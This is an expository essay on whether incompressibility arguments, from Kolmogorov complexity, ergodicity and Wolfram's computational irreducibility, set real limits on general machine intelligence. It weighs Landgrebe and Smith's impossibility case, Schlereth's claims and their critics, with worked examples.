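# Do incompressibility arguments place real limits on general machine intelligence?

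## What it means for data, a problem or a mind to be incompressible

Incompressibility arguments are attempts to show that intelligence has limits because some things have no description shorter than themselves, or because nobody can work out their behavior faster than it happens. Physicists, philosophers and computer scientists have made such arguments about the weather, human societies, the range of all possible problems, and the brain. Some conclude that no machine will ever match a person, others only that every mind, human or artificial, has the same limits. The premises differ a good deal, but the arguments use the same small body of mathematics. Claude Shannon worked out part of it in the 1940s, and most of the rest dates from the 1960s.

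### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x and halts. Three people arrived at the idea independently. Ray Solomonoff wanted a theory of prediction, Andrey Kolmogorov a measure of information, and Gregory Chaitin a definition of randomness. Since any digital record is a string, the definition applies to photographs, genomes and weather archives as well as text.

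Regular strings have low complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. Some strings that look like noise also have low complexity. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, imagines that Alice wants to send Bob the first ten billion digits of π. If she encodes them by digit frequency, she needs about 33 billion bits, because all ten digits are about equally common. She could instead send a one-line formula for π and have Bob's computer calculate the digits.

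A string is incompressible if it has no description appreciably shorter than itself. The shortest program for such a string is essentially one that contains the whole string and prints it. Every string has a program of this kind, so K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, is at most slightly more than the length of x.

The definition counts a program's length and ignores its running time, so a three-line program that takes a billion years to finish is still a short description. Some of the arguments about limits are about time instead. They concern processes that are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. Such a process can still have a very short description.

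The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. Take Java and LISP as an example. Someone can write a LISP program that translates Java into LISP. Putting that translator in front of any Java program gives a LISP program for the same string, so K measured in LISP exceeds K measured in Java by at most the length of the translator. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

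The constant hardly matters for a string of many billions of bits, but for a short string it can outweigh everything else, and Grünwald and Vitányi accept that a bare statement of the form "K(x) = b" does not mean very much. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that if the string is fixed before the languages are chosen, the complexities that two languages assign to it can differ by any amount. So anyone who puts a figure on the complexity of a brain has to name a language, and the figure is meaningful only if it is large compared with the length of the programs that translate between that language and the alternatives.

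### Why nobody can compute it

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Running every possible program, shortest first, and stopping at the first one that prints the string doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no general test can identify them all. Zhang (2026) explains in *What AI Cannot Solve* that finding a short program is easier than proving that none is shorter, because a shorter one may still be running, and waiting longer may never reveal whether it would print the string.

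The proof that no method can compute K adapts an old paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", a phrase which describes that number in under twenty words. Suppose that some program M does compute K. Now write a second program that contains M, goes through all strings in order, and prints the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. Say that M and the search loop take up 10,000 bits. Writing down the number one million, with a marker for where it ends, takes about 41 more. The second program is then roughly 10,041 bits long, but it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If M is much bigger than 10,000 bits, a bigger target than a million gives the same contradiction. Writing down a target B takes only about 2 log₂ B bits, so a large enough target always exceeds the program's length,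 and therefore M cannot exist.

It is far easier to show that a string is compressible than to show that it is incompressible. A short program that outputs the string is enough to show that it is compressible, and any ordinary file-compression tool gives an upper bound on K. Infinitely many strings are incompressible, but Grünwald and Vitányi prove that any sound formal system (one that proves only true statements) can prove this for only finitely many of them. Someone who claims that a record of the world has no short description therefore cannot normally establish this from the record. They can say only that nobody has found a pattern yet, and a person who did not know a formula for π could say the same of its digits.

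Zhang stresses that results like this theorem rule out a guarantee that covers all inputs, but do not make every case unsolvable. A program may well find very good descriptions of the strings that people care about.

### Almost every string is incompressible

Proofs about individual strings may be out of reach, but counting shows that incompressible strings are nearly all the strings there are.

Take the strings that are n bits long. There are 2ⁿ of them. To shorten one by ten bits or more, one needs a program of at most n − 10 bits, and the number of programs that short is

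1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ of the 2ⁿ n-bit strings can be shortened by at least ten bits. That is fewer than one in 512. For twenty bits, it is fewer than one in 524,288. These bounds don't depend on the length of the strings or the programming language, and they apply to any code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity.

This is a strong result about strings drawn uniformly at random. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) state the same bound in general form (a random string has at most a 2¹⁻ᵏ chance of shrinking by k bits) and point out that real datasets look nothing like random draws, since they compress well. So the counting argument cannot show that any part of the actual world is incompressible without a further reason to think that part resembles a random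 draw.

### Better prediction is shorter code

Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single string, while Shannon entropy is defined for a random source. Entropy is the average number of bits per outcome that the best possible code needs. If the outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them. The term log₂(1/p) is called surprise, and it is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely.

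If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries about 0.15 bits of surprise and tails about 3.32, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits a toss.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, recording its tosses can take less than one bit per toss on average. This requires encoding several tosses together and giving common runs short codewords. With blocks of three, HHH occurs 73% of the time and can have a one-bit codeword. The three blocks with exactly one tail get three bits each, and the four rarer blocks get five. That averages 1.6 bits per block, or 0.53 per toss. Longer blocks bring the average closer to 0.47 bits per toss, the minimum for any code. Bédard also gives likely outcomes short codewords in an example of a race among eight horses with very unequal chances of winning, which reduces the average message from three bits to two.

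A forecaster can take the place of the code. Before each toss, it states a probability for heads, and its log loss is the surprise of the outcome under that probability. A standard technique called arithmetic coding turns any such forecaster into a code whose total length is within about two bits of the total log loss, so the two are practically the same. Here is the log loss of different forecasts on the biased coin.

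| Stated probability of heads | Bits when heads | Bits when tails | Average bits per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.68 |

A forecast of 0.9, which matches the coin's true probability of heads, gives the shortest code. Underconfident and overconfident forecasts both waste bits. A forecast of 0.99 does worse than 0.7 because it makes the code for each of the rare tails so long.

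No forecaster who sees only the past tosses can beat 0.47 on average, but that limit depends on what the forecaster can observe. Extra information about an outcome never raises the average uncertainty about it and often lowers it, so someone who could measure how the coin left the thumb might do much better.

The two measures nearly agree on long strings. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the shortest program that outputs a given long run of n tosses of such a coin is almost certainly about 0.47n bits long. More generally, the entropy of a computable process roughly equals the expected Kolmogorov complexity of its output.

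### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Solomonoff proposed an answer to what the best possible predictor would look like, now called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computable hypothesis about how the data arise a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the hypothesis's program. It then predicts with the weighted average of them all, and as data come in, it moves weight towards the hypotheses that have predicted well. If a hypothesis starts with weight 2⁻ᵏ, the total log loss of the mixture exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most k bits, on every sequence, however long. Learning a regularity that takes a 1,000-bit program to express therefore adds at most about 1,000 bits to the total loss.

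No computer can run this predictor, and Sterkenburg uses an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no predictor a computer can run can fully replace it. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor has just given a probability of one half or less. This rule is a program, so the sequence has a computable pattern, but the predictor never learns it. Every learner we can build therefore has inductive biases, assumptions that lead it to prefer some generalisations over others, and these will work well in some circumstances and badly in others. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that even the ideal predictor depends on the choice of universal machine (in effect, the programming language), because different machines give different starting weights and so different predictions.

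### Data, problems and minds

A claim that intelligence faces something incompressible may be about the data the world produces, the set of problems to be solved, or the agent that solves them. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

How far data can be compressed depends heavily on what exactly is being described. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* uses the universe as an example. If the laws of physics fit on a sheet of paper, and a program that runs them produces everything that ever happens, then the universe has a Kolmogorov complexity of perhaps a few hundred bits. Earth alone has a far higher complexity, because a program that prints only Earth must also specify where Earth is in all that output. A part can therefore be much more complex than the whole, so the history of one city can be complex even if physics is simple.

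A short description of data can be useful even if the exact record is incompressible. Grünwald and Vitányi distinguish the structure in a set of data from the accidental remainder. An astronomer's observations consist of a law of gravity, some starting conditions, and measurement errors. The errors are incompressible, but the astronomer doesn't need them. Likewise, someone sending a picture of rain down a narrow channel can just say that it is raining and let the receiver place the drops at random. Describing a system by a few large-scale variables and dropping the fine detail is called coarse-graining. A sceptic who relies on incompressible data has to show that what remains after coarse-graining is too little for the purpose.

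A problem can be incompressible even if none of its questions is mysterious. A problem here is a rule that assigns answers to questions, such as which emails are spam or which tumours are malignant. The answers, written in a row, form a string, so the counting argument applies to them. Nearly every possible row of answers is incompressible, and for such a row, the answers a learner has already seen don't help it predict the others. Goldblum and colleagues prove a version of this for randomly assigned labels, showing that once the dataset is large enough, no classifier of bounded size does appreciably better than guessing. Counting all possible problems does not settle whether the problems people want to solve have enough in common for one learner to handle them.

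A mind would be incompressible if no program much shorter than a full description of it could do what it does. People who believe the human brain is incompressible think engineers cannot capture it in anything simpler than a brain. A theorem also shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. But adding complexity does not by itself make a system more capable. *Complexity and Intelligence* observes that a system that takes in many random bits raises its Kolmogorov complexity without getting better at mathematics.

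A mind can also be small relative to its environment. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a computation inside a larger one. In their model, the environment always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. This limit would apply to people as well as computers.

Incompressibility in data, in a problem or in a mind does not imply incompressibility in the other two. The tosses of a fair coin are about as incompressible as data can be, yet the best predictor of them is a tiny program that gives heads a probability of one half every time. So an incompressible world would not necessarily require a very complex mind to do well in it.

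### Two questions to ask of any limit

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform a very wide range of tasks, as people do. It differs from universal intelligence, a mathematical measure of performance averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. The agent that would score highest on this measure, AIXI, relies on Solomonoff induction, and Lewandowski and colleagues describe it as having no limit on its capacity but being uncomputable. People fall far short of that ideal but can still run hospitals and prove theorems, so a proof that no machine can reach it is weak evidence about whether a machine can have general intelligence.

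Similar reasoning applies to the other limits, which suggests first asking whether a given limit also applies to people. If it does, it is no reason to expect machines to fall short of people, who got as far as they have under the same limit. Anyone who proposes a limit that applies only to machines should be able to say what people have that exempts them.

It also matters how much headroom there is, meaning the gap between current human performance at a task and the best possible performance. If the headroom is small, a machine can at most match people or do slightly better, but if it is large, a machine can far outperform people even when the limit is real.

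Suppose gamblers who bet on the biased coin tend to put the chance of heads at 0.7. They lose 0.64 bits a toss against a floor of 0.47, so the headroom is 0.17 bits. A machine that has worked out the true odds will gain all of that and no more. The machine and the gamblers have the same floor if both see only the past tosses. A high-speed camera pointed at the thumb might lower the machine's floor, but the gamblers could use one too.

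## The case that living and social systems cannot be modelled by machines

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that machines will never have general intelligence, because nobody can adequately model a human being or a human society mathematically. They do not use Kolmogorov complexity. They claim that mathematics can describe only part of such systems, and that a machine would need the part that mathematics leaves out. They also think this limit applies only to machines, so if they are right, no machine will ever match a person.

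### From complex systems to impossibility

In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument of the first. The 2022 edition sets it out in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
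3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore, an AGI is impossible.

They believe nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term for systems such as organisms, societies and conversations, which they contrast with "logic systems", whose behavior explicit equations can capture. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the first edition, counts seven features that they attribute to complex systems. Such a system gains and loses parts over time, and its parts have different functions, which can change. All four basic physical forces act in it at once. A steady supply of energy keeps it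 out of equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings shifts, small differences in its starting state can grow large, and it is non-ergodic.

Faster computers would not help, because a computer runs an algorithm that implements a model, and without an adequate model there is nothing suitable to run. Landgrebe and Smith accept that organisms obey the laws of physics, and they do not believe the mind contains anything non-physical. They also accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and give large language models as an example, since these produce mostly correct syntax. But they deny that any model could capture the total behavior of a brain.

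### Ergodicity and the gamble

Ergodicity is at the center of the newest version of the argument, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026) published as *Why machines will still not rule the world*. A process is ergodic if its average over time along one history equals its average over all possible histories. For a quantity X that varies with time t, this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞,

where E[X] is the average over all histories. The process is non-ergodic if the time average never settles down, or if it settles on something other than E[X] in more than a negligible share of histories.

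Their everyday example of an ergodic system is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere over time. Such a system has no separate regions where a history can get stuck. In a non-ergodic system, what an observer sees along one history can depend on where that history started and what has happened since.

They take a second example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth across all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5% each time.

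If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the average final amount is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 wins to make money, and only about 14% of players get them. The average is high because a few players become enormously rich, so it is a very bad guide to what will happen to any one player.

The link to machine learning is an assumption about where data come from. Training looks for a model with a low average error on the examples it has. This average is a good estimate of future error if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith write D₀ for the training distribution and D₁ for the distribution that the model meets in use, and express the trouble as

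D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀,

meaning that the model will meet cases of a kind that its training did not cover. Excellent results in training and testing then guarantee nothing about future performance. They hold that this condition is always true of human behavior, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, and that nobody can therefore draw an adequate sample of it.

The problem they describe is real. A retailer's model trained on ten ordinary years of sales can be useless in the first month of a pandemic, and training it on twenty ordinary years would have been no better.

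### A non-ergodic process that is easy to learn

But a non-ergodic process is not necessarily hard to learn. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin forever. Averaged over all possible histories, 50% of the tosses are heads. In any one history, the share of heads approaches either 20% or 80%, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition.

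It is also trivial to learn. If eight of the first ten tosses are heads, the odds in favor of the 0.8 coin are

(0.8/0.2)⁸ × (0.2/0.8)² = 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1,

and a forecaster should put the chance of heads on the next toss at just under 0.8.

A forecaster who always predicts 0.5, the average over all histories, loses one bit per toss. A forecaster who starts with equal weight on the two coins and updates after each toss loses about 0.72 bits per toss, plus at most one bit in total for not knowing at the start which coin was used. Over 1,000 tosses, the first forecaster loses 1,000 bits and the second loses about 723. Solomonoff induction has a similar guarantee, and neither it nor AIXI assumes ergodicity.

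The gamble is easy to learn too. Anyone who watches a few dozen rounds can see that the factors are 1.5 and 0.6 and come up about equally often, and can work out that most players will go broke. Landgrebe and Smith expect a reply like this, and say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns. If they are right, those systems are hard to model because they lack recurrent patterns, which is a different property from non-ergodicity.

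An ergodic process can also violate their condition on training data. For example, a market that switched at random between calm and panic, with each spell lasting fifty years on average, would be ergodic because its long-run averages would converge. But a model trained on twenty years of calm would have no data from a panic.

So the argument needs a stronger premise, such as that organisms and societies keep changing in ways their past does not help predict. The harm change does to a forecaster depends on how fast it comes. Suppose someone swaps the coin for the other one at some unannounced point in the 1,000 tosses. A forecaster can give equal weight to each of the 2,000 combinations of starting coin and swapping point. Not knowing the true combination then adds at most log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits, bringing the total to about 733 bits, still far below 1,000. But if someone swapped the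 coins every few tosses, evidence about the current coin would be out of date almost as soon as it arrived, and the forecaster would gain little from it.

Some features of a society change by the hour, while others, such as grammar or people's wish to be paid, change very little in a lifetime. How well a model can learn a task depends on which of these the task involves. When the data no longer follow the distribution the model was trained on, the usual guarantee of low error no longer holds, but the model may still do well if most of what it learned remains true.

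### Universal approximation and the simulated brain

A common objection to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorems, proved in 1989. These show that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. If intelligent behavior is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, then some network comes very close to it.

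Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems prove only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data would find it. They add that the theorems apply to a fixed function on a fixed range of inputs, and that a complex system has neither.

The argument about training is right, but the one about fixed functions is weaker. The coin in the example differs from one run to the next, but the best rule for predicting it stays the same. The rule starts with even odds on the 0.8 coin, multiplies them by four for every head, and divides them by four for every tail, so it is a fixed function from the tosses so far to a forecast. A learner can use a fixed rule in a changing world if the rule takes in enough of the recent past.

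Another objection comes from physics. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, holds that a universal computer (in the strict form, a quantum computer) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate one.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that it covers only systems whose equations and starting state are already known. For a brain, this would mean knowing the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could take the measurements.

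That is a good answer to anyone who plans to build an AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but it also narrows Landgrebe and Smith's claim. They say they do not consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable once known, so the only obstacle is that people cannot obtain the model.

They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But the brain itself is not an exact predictive model of such an environment either. A simulation that did whatever the brain would have done would be as intelligent as the brain.

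### Whether a machine needs a model of a brain

The argument depends heavily on the premise that emulating the brain is the only way to build an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith say they considered and rejected the alternatives. But under their definition, a machine that does not emulate the brain also counts as an AGI if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

The computer scientist William Rapaport thinks this premise is mistaken. His paper *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another's behavior if it computes the same function by any method. It emulates that behavior if it also uses the same method, perhaps down to the same data structures. Two programs that sort a list by different steps, for example, simulate but don't emulate each other. Rapaport thinks that most AI researchers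 want only simulation. In his view, there is no generic brain to copy, and a machine only has to fall within the range of human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith also demand more accuracy than people have. They ask for self-driving cars with the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can give. Rapaport would want to know whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He thinks partial models may even be necessary for acting in the world, and borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. A hot-air balloonist has no use for a description of every atom of gas in the balloon, and most of that information would be a distraction. Leaving out such detail is called coarse-graining, and it works here because the balloon's flight depends on very little of it.

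Simon makes a similar point about hurricanes. Forecasters may never be able to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can still build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Copying a particular person's mind might be as hard as predicting a particular hurricane, but an AGI only needs to be a new example of a type. Simon points out that the relevant type is a system with human-level intelligence, not a system as complex as a human. He grants that nobody has yet shown that a computer can produce human-level intelligence without an adequate model of some complex system.

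Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people cope with complex surroundings, so a machine would have to as well. Simon asks what coping means when those surroundings include hurricanes and stock market crashes. If it means getting by with rough and often mistaken forecasts, such forecasts should be enough for a machine too, and if it means doing much better than that, people do not cope.

A weaker argument is that a mind need not copy a brain but must itself be a complex system. Simon sees no clear reason why a computer could not run such a system. A neural network's parameters change throughout training, and training often gets stuck in one of many local minima (settings that no small adjustment improves), so the result depends partly on the starting point. Simon considers this enough to make training non-ergodic.

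That leaves the claim that nobody can model complex systems adequately. Rapaport distinguishes an "epistemic cannot", meaning that no currently known method works, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no method could work. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version but give evidence only for the epistemic one. They cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about complex systems. The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a similar reason, since a perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics and nobody has identified a law that an AGI would break.

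Landgrebe and Smith think that modelling complex systems would take discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. They say that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg both concluded that no such advance would ever come. Rapaport regards this as an appeal to authority, and says that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite. In it, Stefan Thurner and his co-authors describe such systems as "algorithmic" and reject the idea that they are incomprehensible by nature.

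Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to showing that no ladder is long enough to reach the moon, which does not rule out a rocket. In 2023 he doubted that neural networks would be enough by themselves, so his criticism does not depend on confidence in the methods of that time.

### What benchmark failures show

Landgrebe and Smith know that many people will cite the test scores of AI systems, and they devote much of their 2026 paper to problems with the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair, was a standard measure of programming ability until OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some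 of the reference solutions from memory. The designers of SWE-bench Pro used private code to prevent this. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

These flaws can make a model look better or worse than it is, because memorised answers raise its score and tests that reject correct work lower it. Landgrebe and Smith also note that SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and harder by design, which explains some of the drop.

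Their conclusion is more cautious than their paper's title. They argue that the audits weaken the empirical case for general intelligence, but concede that flaws in the benchmarks are not empirical evidence for the impossibility thesis.

They do make one prediction that new results could refute, which is that if evaluators keep renewing their tests with material held back from training, machines will prove unable to cope with sequences of tokens (words and parts of words) that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this was already false when they wrote it, because a model that repairs 23% of the faults in private code is coping with sequences it has not seen. They acknowledge that models show measurable performance on such tests. They might mean only that performance on new material will stay low, but that would be a forecast about how well learned patterns carry over to new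 cases, and it does not follow from the definition of ergodicity.

### Whether social meaning is incompressible

Max Schlereth, of USTP St. Pölten in Austria, argues directly from Kolmogorov complexity in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, which he posted under the name ICBTheory (2025). He claims that many real-world problems, particularly those that involve social meaning and shifting context, are "formally incompressible and thus unlearnable by any finite algorithm". He says that the shortest description of such a problem is the problem itself, and that nobody can generalise from what they cannot compress. He presents this as the last of three barriers to AGI, after one from computability and one from entropy.

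It is reasonable to infer that an incompressible problem is unlearnable if its answers have no pattern, so the argument depends on whether social meaning has a pattern. As with other records of the world, nobody could normally prove from a record of conversations that it has none.

There is also good reason to think it is false. The word "fine" can express agreement, resentment or a wish to end the discussion, depending on who says it, in what tone and after what. A list of every possible conversation with its correct interpretation would be far too long for anyone to memorise, yet people understand most remarks they have never heard before. If the list had no pattern, they could only guess at conversations they had not memorised. So either the list has a great deal of structure, or people have some ability that no program could have, and that second claim would need its own argument.

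In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say that people understand each other because they share a common ground of knowledge and because language itself narrows down what a speaker could mean. If so, meaning depends on context in regular ways, and a learner can pick up regularities.

In *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, Schlereth (2025) also tries to derive incompressibility from heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes are common enough to make the average infinite. He thinks such distributions are typical of social life and entrepreneurship. He claims that under them entropy is undefined, Kolmogorov complexity becomes infinite and compression is impossible. A longer formal version (2025) repeats the claim that entropy diverges.

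His formula gives an outcome x a probability proportional to x^−α, with α at most 1. Over an unlimited range this is not a probability distribution, because the probabilities add up to infinity. He may mean that the chance of exceeding x falls off like x^−α, a common definition of a heavy tail. But then the conclusion about entropy is wrong. Suppose the outcome is a positive whole number, and each n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)). The chance of exceeding n is 1/(n + 1), so α is 1. The average outcome is infinite, but the entropy is only about 2.95 bits, and a good code can record each outcome in about three bits on average. The Kolmogorov complexity of any finite record is also finite, since it is never much more than the record's length.

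He also argues that a system with a finite set of symbols cannot invent new concepts, so an AI trained only on Newtonian physics could never arrive at relativity. But a finite alphabet can express any concept that a person can write down, and Einstein explained relativity in ordinary words and existing mathematical notation.

Schlereth's main theorem is that for any program that always gives an answer, and any margin of error, there is some problem on which the program misses the best answer by at least that margin. He bases the proof on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior. But some programs can still have that property. For example, a program that prints zero on all inputs is easy to write, even though no program can decide, for every program, whether it does this. Schlereth also defines AGI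 as performance at or above the human level on all cognitive tasks, which does not require the best possible answer to every problem.

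## The case that some processes have no shortcut for any mind

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail because nobody can write down the laws of a living system. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram starts instead with systems whose complete rules fit on one line. He thinks nobody can find out what many of these systems will do without working through essentially every step, and he calls such processes computationally irreducible. If he is right, the limit holds for people, machines and anything else that computes, however much they know.

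### Rule 30 by hand

Wolfram's favorite example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all update together at each step. In the simplest kind, a cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible color combinations, and a rule assigns a next color to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Here is rule 30, with 1 for black and 0 for white.

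| Left, center, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New center cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The results read 00011110, which is 30 in binary. Starting from a single black cell, the first rows are:

```
row 0             1
row 1           1 1 1
row 2         1 1 0 0 1
row 3       1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4     1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
row 5   1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
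```

The middle cell of row 2, for example, has 111 above it, so it is 0. The middle cell of row 3 has 100 above it, so it is 1.

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and never seems to start repeating. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that its first billion cells do not fall into a repeating pattern and that 500,025,038 of them are black. That is about 25,000 more than half, while the number of heads in a billion fair coin flips would typically differ from half by about 16,000. He has tried many statistical tests on the column and found no significant departure from randomness.

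Finding the middle cell of row n this way takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for row one million. Some other rules have a far quicker method. In rule 150, the nth cell of the column next to the middle one is black if n written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and white if it ends in an even number. One million in binary has 20 digits, the last six of which are zeros, so the millionth cell is white. Rule 150 differs from rule 30 by one term. If p, q and r are the three cells above, rule 30 gives the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2, and rule 150 is the same without the qr.

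Wolfram offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions about rule 30's middle column. One is whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n steps. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to the *Rule 30* page of Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an amateur project working on them.

### The principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram expects no shortcut because of what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He treats every process as a computation, whether it happens in a row of cells, a hurricane or a brain, and claims that all computations above a very low threshold are equally sophisticated. A mind would have to compute in a more powerful way than rule 30 does to jump ahead of it, and no mind can if the principle is right.

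There is good evidence that the threshold is low. A system is universal if, from a suitable starting state, it can carry out any computation a computer can. Rule 110, another of the 256 rules, is universal. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) reproduces rule 110 with a row of cells that follow three even simpler rules in a repeating order. From random starting rows, this system settles into rule 110's behavior more than 90% of the time.

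The principle is still a conjecture, and nobody has proved that rule 30 is universal. Wolfram writes that the principle "might not be true" in *A New Kind of Science*, a look back at his 2002 book of the same name, and he allows that rule 30 might be doing something fundamentally simpler than a brain does.

Even a proof that rule 30 is universal would not show that it has no shortcut. A laptop is universal, but if it runs a program that counts to a million and stops, anyone can name the last number without waiting for it. Universality concerns what a system can compute from some starting state. Wolfram himself points out that it doesn't establish how long a particular result takes to compute, or anything about a particular starting state, such as a single black cell.

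### Wolfram on AI and larger minds

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram firmly denies that AI will eventually answer all the remaining questions of science. Even with the right rules for a system, a scientist still has to work out what they imply, and if the system is irreducible, this takes as much computation as the system itself performs. He says this holds "with AI or otherwise", so his claim covers human scientists as well as machines.

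He also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's history, then gave it the first half of new histories and had it predict the rest. It did well where the behavior was simple, but was only roughly right where the behavior was complicated. Another network had similar trouble with the three-body problem, which is to work out how three masses move under one another's gravity. He takes that failure as evidence that the problem is irreducible.

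This is weak evidence, since a small network's failure to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists. Wolfram accepts that better engineering could improve his results dramatically and might change his conclusions. The networks also had to produce an answer without running the rule. He agrees that an AI that could run the rule would predict everything correctly, using a lot of computation.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram considers minds with far more than the roughly 10¹⁴ connections of a human brain. He thinks a question about computation in general would leave little to discuss, because brains are already above the threshold for computational equivalence. But he notes that artificial neural networks seem to have gained new abilities at a series of thresholds as they grew, and he asks what qualitatively new abilities might come next. So he does not infer from computational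 equivalence that a larger mind could do nothing new.

### Short to describe, slow to work out

Irreducibility is a different property from incompressibility, though the two are easy to confuse. A program that prints the first billion cells of rule 30's middle column needs only the table of eight results, a loop and the number one billion. Those billion bits therefore have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, even though an ordinary file compressor would almost certainly fail to shrink them.

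| String of a billion symbols | Shortest known description | Work to find the last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| All 1s | A few lines | None |
| Column beside the middle of rule 150 | A few lines | Check up to 30 binary digits |
| Middle column of rule 30 | A few lines | About 10¹⁸ cell updates by the direct method |
| Record of fair coin tosses | The record itself | Look it up |

In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the work behind a string, called logical depth. Roughly, it is the running time of the fastest program that prints the string and is close to the shortest possible length. A string of a billion 1s is shallow because a very short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program just contains the record and prints it. Rule 30's column is deeper if there is no shortcut. A program that stored the whole column would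 be fast, but it would be about a billion bits long, so it doesn't count towards the depth.

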